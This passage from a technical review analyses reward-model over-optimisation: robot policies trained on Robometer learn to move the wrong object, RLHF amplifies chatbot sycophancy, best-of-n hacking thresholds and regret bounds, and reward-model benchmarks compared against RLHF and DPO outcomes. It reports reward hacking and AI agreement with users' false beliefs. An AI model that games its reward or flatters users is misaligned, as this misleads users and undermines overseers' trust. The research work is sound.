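Success also rose, because training turned ineffective attempts into both successes and wrong-object failures. The researchers found this by comparing the same test cases before and after training, in runs from a second starting policy. Across five Robometer runs, 302 failures other than wrong-object ones became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

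The success check does catch cruder faults. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot that learned to collect a rising predicted reward without ever completing its task.

 It never succeeded, so its success rate exposed the problem at once.

Robometer recognises the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction names. When Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with the instruction "pick up the cup", every score fell to almost zero. When they named the upper drawer instead, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher, at 0.75 against 0.60. Liang and colleagues had tried to prevent such errors by training Robometer to give no credit to a video paired with another task's instruction. They had also found that RoboReward often gave top scores to a robot that picked up the wrong object. Robometer's training data may have included too few examples of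 the same action on a neighbouring object, which Luo and colleagues recommend adding.

### Which outcomes grow

The formula for the tilted policy explains why two outcomes can grow together. Let p(c) be the share of the starting policy's attempts that end in outcome c, and M(c) the average of exp(r/β) over those attempts. Under the tilted policy, the share becomes

p(c) · M(c) / M,

where M is the average over all attempts. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the share changes by about p(c)/β times the difference between the outcome's mean reward and the overall mean. Under weak optimisation, an outcome therefore grows if its mean reward is above that of the attempts it competes with. On the drawer task, it competes with all of them.

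Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. Under the simplifying assumption that every attempt scored its group's average, β = 0.5 would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%. With β = 0.01, successes would reach 96% and wrong-object failures would fall to 4%, because the small difference between 0.64 and 0.61 would then have a large effect.

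Real scores vary among attempts with the same outcome, so strong optimisation favours the outcome most common among the highest-scoring attempts. Among 20,992 attempts collected from the second starting policy and its trained versions, 13 of the 16 with the highest Robometer scores were wrong-object failures. Optimising hard enough to reach those scores would lower the success rate.

### Sycophancy in language models

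*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same rule for chatbots that endorse a user's false belief. If each response either agrees with the user or corrects the mistake, weak optimisation increases agreement when agreeing responses have the higher mean reward. For any β, the exact increase is the covariance between agreement and exp(r/β) under the starting policy, divided by Z.

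To see how often this happens, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of several thousand prompts and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher mean score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then used best-of-n sampling with another language model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as predicted. A version of that model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the original, but an overall increase is little evidence of whether the rule works for individual prompts.

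The two sets of responses came from different system instructions, so part of the reward gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging style. Comparing mean rewards can also give the wrong answer under strong optimisation. In an example based on one of theirs, half of the responses agree with the user and always score 1. The other half correct the user and score 0, except for one in a hundred of them, which scores 10. With β = 5, agreement rises to 53%, as expected from the means. With stronger optimisation (β = 2), it falls to 40%, because the rare corrections that score 10 gain much more weight.

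Shapira and colleagues assume that training reaches the exact optimum, but acknowledge that real training may not. The robot experiments are a harder test of this assumption because they compare the predictions with trained policies.

### Choosing among 24 noise sequences

Nobody can compute the best setting of 252 million parameters, so Luo and colleagues built a smaller version of the problem, in which a selector chooses one of 24 fixed noise sequences for a frozen denoiser to refine. The choice of noise affects how the robot moves. The drawer selector consists of 24 probabilities, initially equal. Its exact optimum under a KL penalty with weight β gives sequence k a probability proportional to exp(r̄ₖ/β), where r̄ₖ is the sequence's mean reward.

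The researchers still had to estimate these means, using 456 to 960 attempts per prediction, an average of 19 to 40 per sequence. They excluded attempts produced by the selector whose behaviour they were predicting.

The effect of the reward is much clearer here than in full training. In two drawer runs with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares attempts within small groups, selectors trained on the true reward succeeded in 54 and 58 of 64 attempts. Selectors trained on Robometer succeeded in 4 of 64 each time, down from 12 and 10 before training, and had wrong-object failures in 54 and 53. The optimiser could find good choices when trained on the true reward, so reward error accounts for most of the loss.

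The experiments covered the drawer task and a cube-stacking task, both optimisers, and two reward models, Robometer and LIV, which rates how well the final image matches the instruction. Across 26 settings, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success, where 1 would mean an identical order. Many settings repeat the same task and reward, so they are not 26 independent tests. Differences between a few groups probably contribute much of the correlation. For example, wrong-object failures clearly rose in all five drawer runs with Robometer and in none of the six with LIV. The formula is only approximate for the stacking task, because the selector's choice there depends on the first camera image.

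The way the researchers chose β limits what these correlations can show. For each run, they set β so that the predicted gain in reward equalled the run's actual gain. Of all selectors with a given mean reward, the tilted one has the smallest KL divergence from the starting point, so the comparison tests whether training reached its reward while staying roughly as close to the starting point as possible. Other selectors can earn the same reward with very different outcomes. If two sequences both score 0.9 but only one opens the right drawer, the tilted selector gives them equal probabilities, while another selector could earn the same reward by always choosing one of them.

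The comparison can't show whether training reached the optimum. If a run stopped early, its gain would be smaller and the fitted β larger, but the prediction could match just as well. Measuring the score gap would require taking β from the training objective and computing β · KL(π ‖ π*), which is feasible for a selector with 24 known probabilities.

### Predictions for full training

For the full denoiser, the researchers reweighted the starting policy's 512 attempts by exp(r/β), again fitting β to the measured reward gain. The table compares predicted and measured changes in percentage points. The verifier is a small classifier trained on the simulator's record of which attempts succeeded.

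| Starting policy and reward | Success, predicted | Success, measured | Wrong-object, predicted | Wrong-object, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, Robometer | +9.7 | +10.0 | +7.2 | +10.2 |
| First, true opening | +14.3 | +14.5 | −2.5 | +1.9 |
| Second, Robometer | +4.1 | +8.4 | +3.9 | +3.8 |
| Second, verifier | +33.3 | +15.9 | −5.8 | −1.1 |

The predicted direction is right for every clear change, but some of the predicted sizes are far off. With the verifier, success rose by less than half the predicted amount for the same gain in reward. Reweighting can only make existing behaviour more or less common, whereas training the denoiser can create movements that the starting policy never made. PPO's training objective here also had no penalty for total distance from the starting policy, so the tilted policy wasn't its optimum.

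Training can depart from the tilted policy even when no new outputs are possible. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a small network on 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers, few enough to compute every probability exactly. Their checker gave the same reward to the correct answer and to one chosen wrong answer. Tilting would leave the odds between those two unchanged, so the wrong answer's share of the rewarded probability should have stayed at about 0.13. When each wrong answer earned a reward on only one problem, its share fell to 0.025. When the same wrong answer earned a reward on all 64 problems, its share ended at 0.16, a change within the margin of error. With a learning rate three times as large, the share rose by 0.60.

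The network uses the same parameters for every problem, so a wrong answer that is rewarded on one problem and rejected on the others becomes less likely on all of them. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems that rewarded the wrong answer no longer mattered. An optimum calculated separately for each problem does not include this effect.

### Stacking predictions made before training

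Luo and colleagues ran a stricter test on the stacking task by fixing their predictions before training the full denoiser. The robot must place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stands nearby. The starting policy mostly picks a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy replaces stacking the target. The rule therefore compares the mean rewards of those two outcomes.

Robometer gave higher scores to stacks when the cube came from the second position. With the target cube in the first position and a nearly red decoy in the second, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, so the researchers predicted that training on Robometer's scores would produce more decoy stacks. These rose from 20% to 69% of attempts, while training on the true reward eliminated them. When the two cubes swapped places, target stacks scored higher, so the researchers predicted fewer decoy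 stacks. Training on Robometer's scores then reduced decoy stacks from 18% to zero, and success reached 88%.

In the third arrangement, the target was back in the first position, but training alternated between the nearly red decoy and a blue one. Robometer scored blue stacks very low. The policy had a single position preference for both colours, so the researchers predicted that the blue cases would shift it towards the target. Decoy stacks again fell from 18% to zero.

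These successes depended on knowing which outcomes compete. In the swapped arrangement, decoy stacks averaged about 0.52, above the 0.34 average for all attempts, so the version of the rule used for drawers would have wrongly predicted an increase. The researchers chose the comparison in advance, so they couldn't have adjusted it to fit the results, but anyone applying the rule to a new task must first understand how the policy makes its choices.

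### Removing the misplaced reward

If wrong-object failures grow because Robometer rewards the movement of the wrong object, hiding that movement should stop them. After each simulated attempt, the researchers returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the eight frames again, and scored them with the same Robometer. On the drawer task, the average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61.

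Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as training on the true reward. On the real robot, the resulting policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had risen to 69%, the new policies built none, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

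Rendering the frames again without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, cut drawer successes from 88 to 25 of 512. In nearly all the original successes, the robot had nudged another drawer, so they lost their reward.

The repair requires a simulator and a list of the objects that should stay still. It would probably misjudge a task in which the robot must first move an obstacle that the instruction doesn't mention. Checking mean rewards before training takes fewer attempts, 120 to 512 compared with 5,040 in a training run. Its predictions held in all nine full-training studies, and seven of those predictions were made in advance. But someone has to label the outcomes, so the check can only detect kinds of failure that the developers have thought to look for.

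## Best-of-n selection and tests of reward models

A developer can test a reward model without training a policy on it, by using it to select among n responses written by an existing policy. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, chose this method, called best-of-n, partly because it separates the quality of the reward model from PPO's optimisation. Best-of-n scores all n responses, so it always finds the highest-scoring one, and the search is limited only by n.

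The loss relative to the best possible response has two parts, neither of which can be negative. The first is the gap between the best possible response and the best of the n samples, which depends on the policy and on n. The second is the gap between the best sample and the one the program picked. If only the n samples count as possible outputs, the search is exact and the second gap is the model error.

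In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) drew 20,000 responses per prompt from several small language models and scored them with four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy, relative to no selection, when each reward model is used to pick from 8,192 responses by Phi-3-Mini. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH contains harder ones, and the MMLU column covers mathematics and chemistry questions.

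| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ArmoRM | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

The policy and the search are the same in every row, so the differences within a column come from the reward models. On GSM8K, selecting with OASST did worse than no selection. Llama-RM gained almost twice as much as ArmoRM on MATH but no more on GSM8K, so a reward model's rank depends on the task.

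The win rate may also depend on n. Qin and colleagues measured it on 500 prompts for n from 2 to 256. It peaked at n = 8 with a reward model of 2.8 billion parameters and at n = 64 with a less accurate one of 410 million.

The best-of-n test rarely includes responses that the policy almost never writes. A response with probability p appears among n samples with probability at most np. The one-in-a-billion nonsense response from the essay example would appear in about one in a million tests of 1,000 samples each. PPO might still reach such a response gradually, by first making similar ones more common, so a good best-of-n result doesn't show that a reward model is suitable for training.

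### The hacking threshold

Let u again be the share of the policy's responses that score below a given response, and let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at that rank. Best-of-n picks rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so its expected true reward is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use this formula to show how much depends on the top of the ranking. With 64 samples, 47% of the chosen responses come from the top 1% of scores. Conversely, the top 0.1% can change the result of best-of-10 by at most 1% of the range of true rewards, however bad those responses are.

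As an invented example, let Q(u) = u − u⁹⁹. True reward then rises with the proxy ranking until about the 95th percentile, then falls to zero at the top. The integral is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 99).

| n | Expected true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 |

The best of 100 is no better than a random response, although a test with 10 samples would have made the reward model look good. The peak at n = 10 is what Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the hacking threshold. Beyond it, true reward falls while the proxy score and the KL divergence keep rising. For best-of-n, the threshold satisfies

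∫ Q(u) · (1 + n·log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

which is the condition for V(n) to stop rising.

Khalaf and colleagues also prove that, under two assumptions, the true reward changes direction at most once as n increases. The first is that proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which holds after converting them to ranks if there are no ties. The second is that a larger n shifts probability steadily towards higher ranks, as it does in best-of-n.

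They state this for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose the true reward is 0 in the bottom half of the ranking, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 up to the 99.99th and 1 above that. The expected true reward rises to 0.93 at n = 6, falls to about 0.05 near n = 460 and then climbs towards 1. Gui and colleagues give a sufficient condition, which is that Q(u) has a single peak. V(n) never has more turning points than Q(u), so there is then at most one threshold, and a developer can stop at the first n where another sample no longer helps.

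Finding the threshold requires true scores for a sample of responses. Khalaf and colleagues propose collecting these scores once, from a stronger but more expensive judge, and solving the equation numerically. They tested this on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, using the reward model AlpacaRM as the source of true reward and 44-million-parameter proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. Where true reward rose and then fell, the method found a value of n near the peak. That value applies only to the policy, prompts and reward model used to find it.

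They also tried a softer rule, which picks one of the n responses with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). In an artificial test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, they made the proxy misleading only for its top 5% of scores. With a well-chosen λ, the softer rule gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n at sample sizes of about 50 and above.

### Which errors make the curve fall

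Gui and colleagues analysed best-of-n selection when the true reward is bounded and the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise. The result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. With normally distributed noise, drawing more samples never lowers the expected true reward, which approaches its maximum. With Laplace noise, which produces large errors more often, the expected true reward levels off below the maximum. With heavy-tailed noise, where extreme errors are more common still, a very high score is almost no evidence of quality, and best-of-n becomes no better than random choice as n grows.

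The fall may start far beyond the range of a test. Gui and colleagues simulated Student's t, a heavy-tailed distribution, with different degrees of freedom. With the heaviest tails, the fall was clear within 512 samples. With 30 degrees of freedom, where the distribution looks almost normal, the curve was still rising at 512.

Even normally distributed noise can do harm if its size depends on the quality of the answer. If a reward model's scores are precise for good answers but erratic for bad ones, the highest scores go mostly to bad answers with large positive errors, and best-of-n can do worse than random choice. In one simulation where this kind of noise made true quality fall as n increased, the reward model still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

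### Regret with an imperfect reward

Huang and colleagues ask how much true reward best-of-n must lose in the worst case. They measure regret as the average true reward of a good comparison policy π* minus that of best-of-n. Their bound depends on two quantities. The reward error ε² is the average squared difference between proxy and true rewards over the base policy's responses. Coverage measures how well the base policy π₀ covers the responses that π* would give:

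C = Σ π*(y) · π*(y)/π₀(y).

If the base policy solves a problem 1% of the time, and π* is the same policy restricted to its correct answers, C is 100. A larger C means worse coverage.

With true and proxy rewards between 0 and R, and n large enough compared with C, the regret is at most a constant times

R · C · log(R/ε)/n + √(n·ε²).

Optimiser error shrinks as n grows, because the samples are more likely to include a good response, but model error grows because selection favours responses that the proxy overrates. Suppose the proxy's mean squared error over the base model's responses is ε². Best-of-n makes each response at most n times as probable as it was under the base model, so the mean squared error over the selected responses is at most nε², and the average error is at most ε√n.

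An invented example shows how a small average error can lead to a large loss. Suppose 99% of responses are worth 0.5 and score 0.5, while the other 1% are worth 0.4 but score slightly above 0.5. The typical error, ε, is about 0.01. A random response falls short of 0.5 by 0.001 on average. The highest-scoring of 100 responses is an overrated one 63% of the time, so it falls short by 0.063 on average.

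Even with the best choice of n, regret can shrink as slowly as ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's typical error. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee regret below about √(C·ε²), which shrinks in proportion to ε. Ignoring logarithms, reducing ε by a factor of 1,000 would reduce worst-case regret by a factor of 100 for tuned best-of-n and 1,000 for an ideal method.

Their own method closes this gap. It weights each response in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, and gives no weight to responses below the cutoff. The weights rise linearly with the score, while the tilted policy's rise exponentially, so a rare response with an extreme score gains less. A setting separate from n controls the method's caution, so its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows.

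With 8,192 responses, the new method turned OASST's 5.6% loss on GSM8K into a 0.9% gain, but with Llama-RM it was nearly equal to best-of-n. The comparison favours the new method because the researchers chose its best caution setting but kept n fixed for best-of-n. They also explain that the theoretical gap may not appear on these tasks because every answer is either right or wrong. In that case, π* raises the probability of all correct answers by the same factor, and a well-chosen n makes best-of-n nearly optimal.

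### Regret measured in win rates

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion by defining regret differently. They compare policies by their win rate against the base policy, as judged by the true reward. They measure the reward model by its pairwise error, the probability that it ranks two random responses from the base policy differently from the true reward, counting a disagreement over a tie as half. Doubling every score changes neither of these quantities nor the response that best-of-n selects.

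Their measure of coverage is the part of π* that exceeds M times the base policy:

E(M) = Σ max(0, π*(y) − M · π₀(y)).

In the example with a 1% success rate, E(50) is 0.5 and E(100) is zero. If δ is the pairwise error, the win-rate regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

n · δ · log(1/δ) + E(n/log(1/δ)).

Sriraman and Block prove that, when n is well chosen, no method that only samples and scores responses can improve on this worst-case guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor. This is consistent with the earlier result because the difficult cases for average reward involve rare responses with unusual true rewards, which hardly affect a win rate. A slightly worse answer and a dangerous one count the same in a win rate, so average reward is the better measure when a few responses could do great harm.

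Their proof splits the regret in a way that resembles the two-bracket accounting. Write W for the true win rate and Ŵ for the win rate according to the reward model. Let π′ be the closest policy to π* that makes no response more than M times as probable as the base policy does. The regret of best-of-n is

[W(π*) − Ŵ(π′)] + [Ŵ(π′) − Ŵ(best-of-n)] + [Ŵ(best-of-n) − W(best-of-n)].

The first bracket combines reward-model error on good responses with the loss from limiting π*. The middle bracket is the search shortfall, since both of its win rates come from the reward model. It can be negative because π′ is a truly good policy rather than the reward model's optimum, so best-of-n may well beat π′ under the reward model. The last bracket is the amount by which the reward model overrates best-of-n's choices.

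Best-of-n can still lead to reward hacking under this measure, because the term n·δ·log(1/δ) grows with n. The last bracket is at most nδ, so a pairwise error of 1% can cause a loss of at most 10 percentage points when n is 10, but at n = 100 this limit reaches 100 points and rules nothing out. Real reward models reach that point at much smaller n. Those that Qin and colleagues tested agreed with human choices in 57% to 78% of comparisons. If the best of these also had a pairwise error of 22% on the policy's own responses, the limit would exceed 100 points at n = 5, although best-of-n often keeps improving well beyond that.

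Sriraman and Block propose drawing N responses and returning one at random from the top N/M, with M fixed in advance. Increasing N makes the cutoff for the top 1/M more accurate without making the selection stricter. In the example where Q(u) is u − u⁹⁹, choosing from the top 10% gives a true reward of 0.85 for large N, compared with a peak of 0.82 for best-of-n. Choosing from the top 1% gives only 0.36, so M still needs tuning.

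### Low average error and high regret

Developers would like to predict the loss from optimising a reward model before they optimise it. The most obvious measure is the model's average error on data like its training data, but low training error does not guarantee low regret, as Fluri, Lang and colleagues point out in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024).

Suppose there are finitely many responses, each with probability at least p in the data, and the proxy's average absolute error over the data is e. Then its error on any single response is at most e/p. The proxy's optimum b has at least as high a proxy score as the true optimum c, so the model error, J(c) − J(b), is at most 2e/p. A small enough average error therefore guarantees low regret. But for a language model, p may be one in a billion or less, and e would have to be even smaller than p for the guarantee to be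 useful.

A reward model can have a serious fault however small its average error on the data. If a worthless response has a probability of 0.0005 in the data and the reward model gives it a score of 1, it adds only 0.0005 to the average error. If the model scores every other response correctly and the best of them is worth 0.9, an exact optimiser would pick the worthless response, with a regret of 0.9. If the policy samples from the same distribution as the data, best-of-100 would pick that response only about 5% of the time, but best-of-10,000 would pick it about 99% of the time.

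### Accuracy and later regret

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the preferred response higher. Wen, Lou and colleagues (*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, 2024) measured how well accuracy predicts regret. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter network, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. They optimised the policy against each model, once with best-of-n and once with PPO without a KL penalty.

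They scored each result by the ratio

[J(π) − J(π₀)] / [J(π_gold) − J(π₀)],

where J is the average gold reward, π is the policy optimised against the proxy, and π_gold is the policy optimised against the gold reward with the same method and settings. A ratio of 1 means that the proxy cost nothing. Like the robot experiments with a true-reward control, the ratio mainly reflects the choice of reward but doesn't give the model error.

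The table shows rank correlations between this ratio and several measures on the prompts of RewardBench, a widely used reward-model benchmark.

| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original pairs | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy with two new responses per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy with five new responses per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Calibration error | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Wen and colleagues call the link with accuracy weak. That understates a correlation of 0.75, although reward models with similar accuracy did lead to quite different losses. The 90 pairs reuse ten policies per optimiser, so they are far from 90 independent results. The correlation with best-of-n results was lower when the reward models differed in amount of training data than when they differed in size.

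The reward model's accuracy best predicted regret when measured on pairs of middle-ranked and poor responses for best-of-n, and on pairs of high-ranked and middle-ranked responses for PPO. The researchers suggest that PPO optimises harder and so depends more on how the reward model orders very good responses.

### Predicting over-optimisation from accuracy

Wen and colleagues define the degree of over-optimisation as a policy's average gold reward divided by its average proxy reward. Despite the name, a value of 1 means no over-optimisation. Unlike the proxy–gold gap, this ratio is undefined at the starting policy if both averages are zero there.

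They derive its expected value for the regressional Goodhart effect, with normally distributed gold rewards and noise. If the variances are s² and v², the expected gold reward is a fixed fraction of the proxy score, and that fraction is the degree of over-optimisation:

D = s²/(s² + v²).

This step assumes that the optimiser selects responses only by their proxy scores. Best-of-n does so, but PPO may change responses in other ways.

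Accuracy depends on the same two variances. For two random responses, the difference in gold reward has variance 2s² and the difference in noise has variance 2v². The reward model orders the pair correctly unless the noise outweighs the gold difference and has the opposite sign. Wen and colleagues compute this probability numerically, but a standard result for normal variables gives an exact formula:

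accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√D)/180°.

An accuracy of 75% implies that D is 0.5, and 90% implies that it is 0.90. For best-of-n, the regret ratio in this model is √D for every n above 1, so a reward model with 75% accuracy would deliver 71% of the gain available from the gold reward. The true reward would never fall, as is always the case with regressional effects of this kind.

Real curves often didn't follow this rule. The gold model's scores hardly dropped under best-of-n when none of its labels were flipped, but they declined for nearly every proxy when 15% were. Pairs with similar accuracy showed both patterns, so the errors can't all be independent normal noise.

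### Benchmarks judged by over-optimisation

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, use the same name for a different measure. They take best-of-n results for up to 1,024 responses and fit the law of Gao and colleagues to the true reward, f, and the proxy reward, g. Their degree of over-optimisation is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true one:

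γ = ∫ |f − g| / ∫ f.

Here zero is ideal. The measure presupposes best-of-n and depends on how the researchers scale the two rewards.

The researchers computed γ for 14 public reward models on 500 mathematics problems, with correct answers as one version of the true reward. γ predicted later accuracy well for both best-of-64 and PPO, with an r² (the share of variation explained) above 0.7 for PPO. The PPO result is more informative, because best-of-64 accuracy on the same problems is nearly a point on the curve that γ summarises. Computing γ takes more than 500,000 responses per reward model, so the researchers looked for tests that predict it with less computation.

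They compared 16 designs. The table gives r² between the test score and γ for five of them, with a mathematics model and a general-purpose model as the policy.

| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Mathematics model | General model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, by a human | One, by an early version of GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, by a human | One, by a randomly chosen model | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, by a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
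| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, by randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three, by randomly chosen models | Three, by randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

RewardBench uses the design in the top row for mathematics, and the resulting score gives almost no information about over-optimisation. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and rewritten ones 407, so a reward model could separate human from machine solutions by length or style without checking the mathematics. In the design with nine incorrect solutions, the reward model passes only if the correct one outscores all nine. This resembles best-of-10, which may be why this design's score predicts a best-of-n measure so well.

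Designs that matched γ more closely didn't always predict PPO results better. One design had an r² near 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO results, where another design exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend γ as a guide, not as the target. With 14 reward models and one subject, small differences between designs may be due to chance.

### Testing the highest scores

A more direct test, suggested by the theory of best-of-n, is to check whether the highest-scoring responses are better than average. Gui and colleagues ran this test on 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When one reward model, Tulu, saw both question and answer, its top-scoring 1% of answers were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average. The top 1% were correct 3.1 points less often than average when it saw only the answer. Without the question, the best n also fell from 64 to 4, and accuracy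 dropped by 6.0 points between n = 4 and n = 256.

They then applied a similar test to 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt. They used half the data to detect a fault and choose a limit on n, and the other half to check whether the limit helped. Faults at the top were rare, and all of them occurred in code generation. The test predicted where a limit would help, but only about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did. Unlike ranking accuracy, it also suggests a value for the limit. The test assumes best-of-n selection, and a pool of 32 responses can't rule out a fall at larger n.

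### Different answers for best-of-n and PPO

Results on these tests may not carry over to training. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a full RLHF run as the gold-standard test. Because it is too expensive for routine use, they built a benchmark of cheaper tasks to predict its outcome. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares its benchmark scores with results from best-of-n selection and PPO. For six reward models closely matched to the policy and its training prompts, benchmark scores ranged from 59.9 to 68.7, but results after PPO ranged only from 59.5 to 60.4. Other reward models, which lacked that match to the policy or the prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n but lagged in PPO.

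*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n but can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one.

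## How the policy class and the training algorithm change what reward errors cost

Even with an accurate reward model, the policy's network may be unable to represent the best behaviour, however long it trains. Training may also progress much faster under one reward model than another, so a more accurate reward can leave the policy further from that reward's optimum. The two-bracket accounting has so far assumed that every policy is reachable and that the optimiser's shortfall does not depend on the reward.

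### Perfect training with limited models

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies the limits of the network by assuming perfect training. It compares RLHF with DPO, which fits the policy directly to the preference data. Both methods have unlimited data and optimise their own objectives exactly, so any remaining loss comes from the reward class (the rewards that the reward model can express) or the policy class (the policies that the network can express). The true objective is the true reward minus the usual KL penalty.

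The paper's main example has three responses, which we can picture as short, medium and long answers. The short and long answers are good and have a true reward of 1, while the medium one is wrong and has a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each answer with probability 1/3, and β is 0.1. Suppose the policy has one parameter, x, that controls how much it favours length. It multiplies the odds of the long answer against the medium one by exp(x/2), and the odds of the short answer against the medium one by exp(−x/2). The policy can therefore make either good answer more likely than the medium one, but not both at once.

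The tilted policy divides its probability almost evenly between the two good answers and has a value of 0.959. The best policy with a single setting has x = 20 or x = −20, almost always gives the same good answer, and has a value of 0.890. RLHF finds this policy because its reward model learns the correct rewards and the policy stage then searches for the best x.

DPO doesn't find it. DPO's implicit reward for the medium answer always lies halfway between those for the other two. In the preference data, people choose equally often between the long and short answers, and prefer each to the medium one 73% of the time. Raising x fits the preference for long over medium better, but it fits the preference for short over medium worse and implies that people prefer long to short. The best compromise is x = 0, which leaves the reference policy unchanged, with a value of 0.667. This is true for any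 β and however large the reward of the good answers.

The table gives the values for all four combinations. A reward model limited to length can only give rewards that rise or fall steadily with length.

| Reward model | Policy | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Unrestricted | Length only | 0.890 | 0.667 |
| Length only | Unrestricted | 0.667 | 0.959 |
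| Length only | Length only | 0.667 | 0.667 |

In the third row, training the reward model produces the same compromise that DPO produced in the second. The reward model gives all three answers the same reward, so the policy stage stays at the reference policy. DPO, which has no separate reward model, reaches the optimum.

Shi and colleagues prove that the first three rows follow a general pattern. If the policy and reward classes are both strong enough, RLHF and DPO do equally well. If only the policy class is too weak, RLHF finds the best policy in the class and DPO can't do better. If only the reward class is too weak, DPO finds the optimum and RLHF can't do better. If both are too weak, the methods do equally well when the two classes have the same limits, and otherwise either can do better.

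In one of their examples with different limits, the reward model can express only one reward function, which gives the long answer 0.1, the medium one 0 and the short one −0.1. RLHF reaches 0.729 and DPO 0.667, although DPO's implicit reward fits the preferences better. RLHF does better because its faulty reward happens to push the policy towards one of the good answers. The researchers conclude that the method with the better reward model produces the better policy, but in this example the better reward model can't simply be the one that fits the preferences more closely.

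Online DPO, which gathers comparisons on the current policy's own responses, doesn't always help. In a version of the second row with larger rewards, it stays at the reference policy even with a sampling rule designed to make its updates resemble those of RLHF. It can help when both classes share the same limits. Suppose the long answer is worth 24, the short one 12 and the medium one 0, with β = 1 and x limited to between −4 and 4. Ordinary DPO stops near x = 1.5, with a value of about 15.6. Online DPO moves to x = 4, with a value of about 20.3, because the policy produces the long answer most often and comparisons that involve it therefore get the most weight.

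### Separating representation error from optimiser error

A limited policy class adds a third term to the accounting. Let c be the best policy overall, c′ the best policy in the class under the true objective, b′ the best policy in the class under the proxy, and a the policy that training produced. Then

J(c) − J(a) = [J(c) − J(c′)] + [J(c′) − J(b′)] + [J(b′) − J(a)].

The first bracket is the representation error, the second is the model error within the class, and the third is the optimiser's contribution. Only the third can be negative. In the second row of the table, RLHF has a representation error of 0.069 and no other loss.

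DPO loses a further 0.223, and whether this is model error or optimiser error depends on the choice of proxy. If the proxy is DPO's implicit reward, the 0.223 is model error, because DPO's policy is the exact optimum for that reward. If the developer treats DPO as a way of maximising a separately trained reward model, it is optimiser error, even though DPO minimised its own training loss perfectly.

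The score gap should also start from b′, the best policy that the network can express. The identity β · KL(π ‖ π*) measures the distance from the tilted policy, so it counts the network's limits as optimiser error. It gives 0.069 for the RLHF policy in the second row, although no optimiser could do better with that network.

Shi and colleagues also give an upper bound on RLHF's loss that separates the two kinds of misfit. The bound is the reward model's largest error on the difference in reward between two responses, plus the largest mismatch between the learned reward and the policy's implicit reward. In the second row, the reward error is zero and the mismatch is 2. The bound therefore shows that the loss comes from the mismatch, but its value of 2 is far above the actual loss of 0.069.

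Nobody can compute b′ for a large network, but any better policy found with the same network shows that the optimiser fell short. For example, the changes to PPO's settings that raised scores on programming problems proved that the network could reach at least the higher score.

### The harder target for the policy

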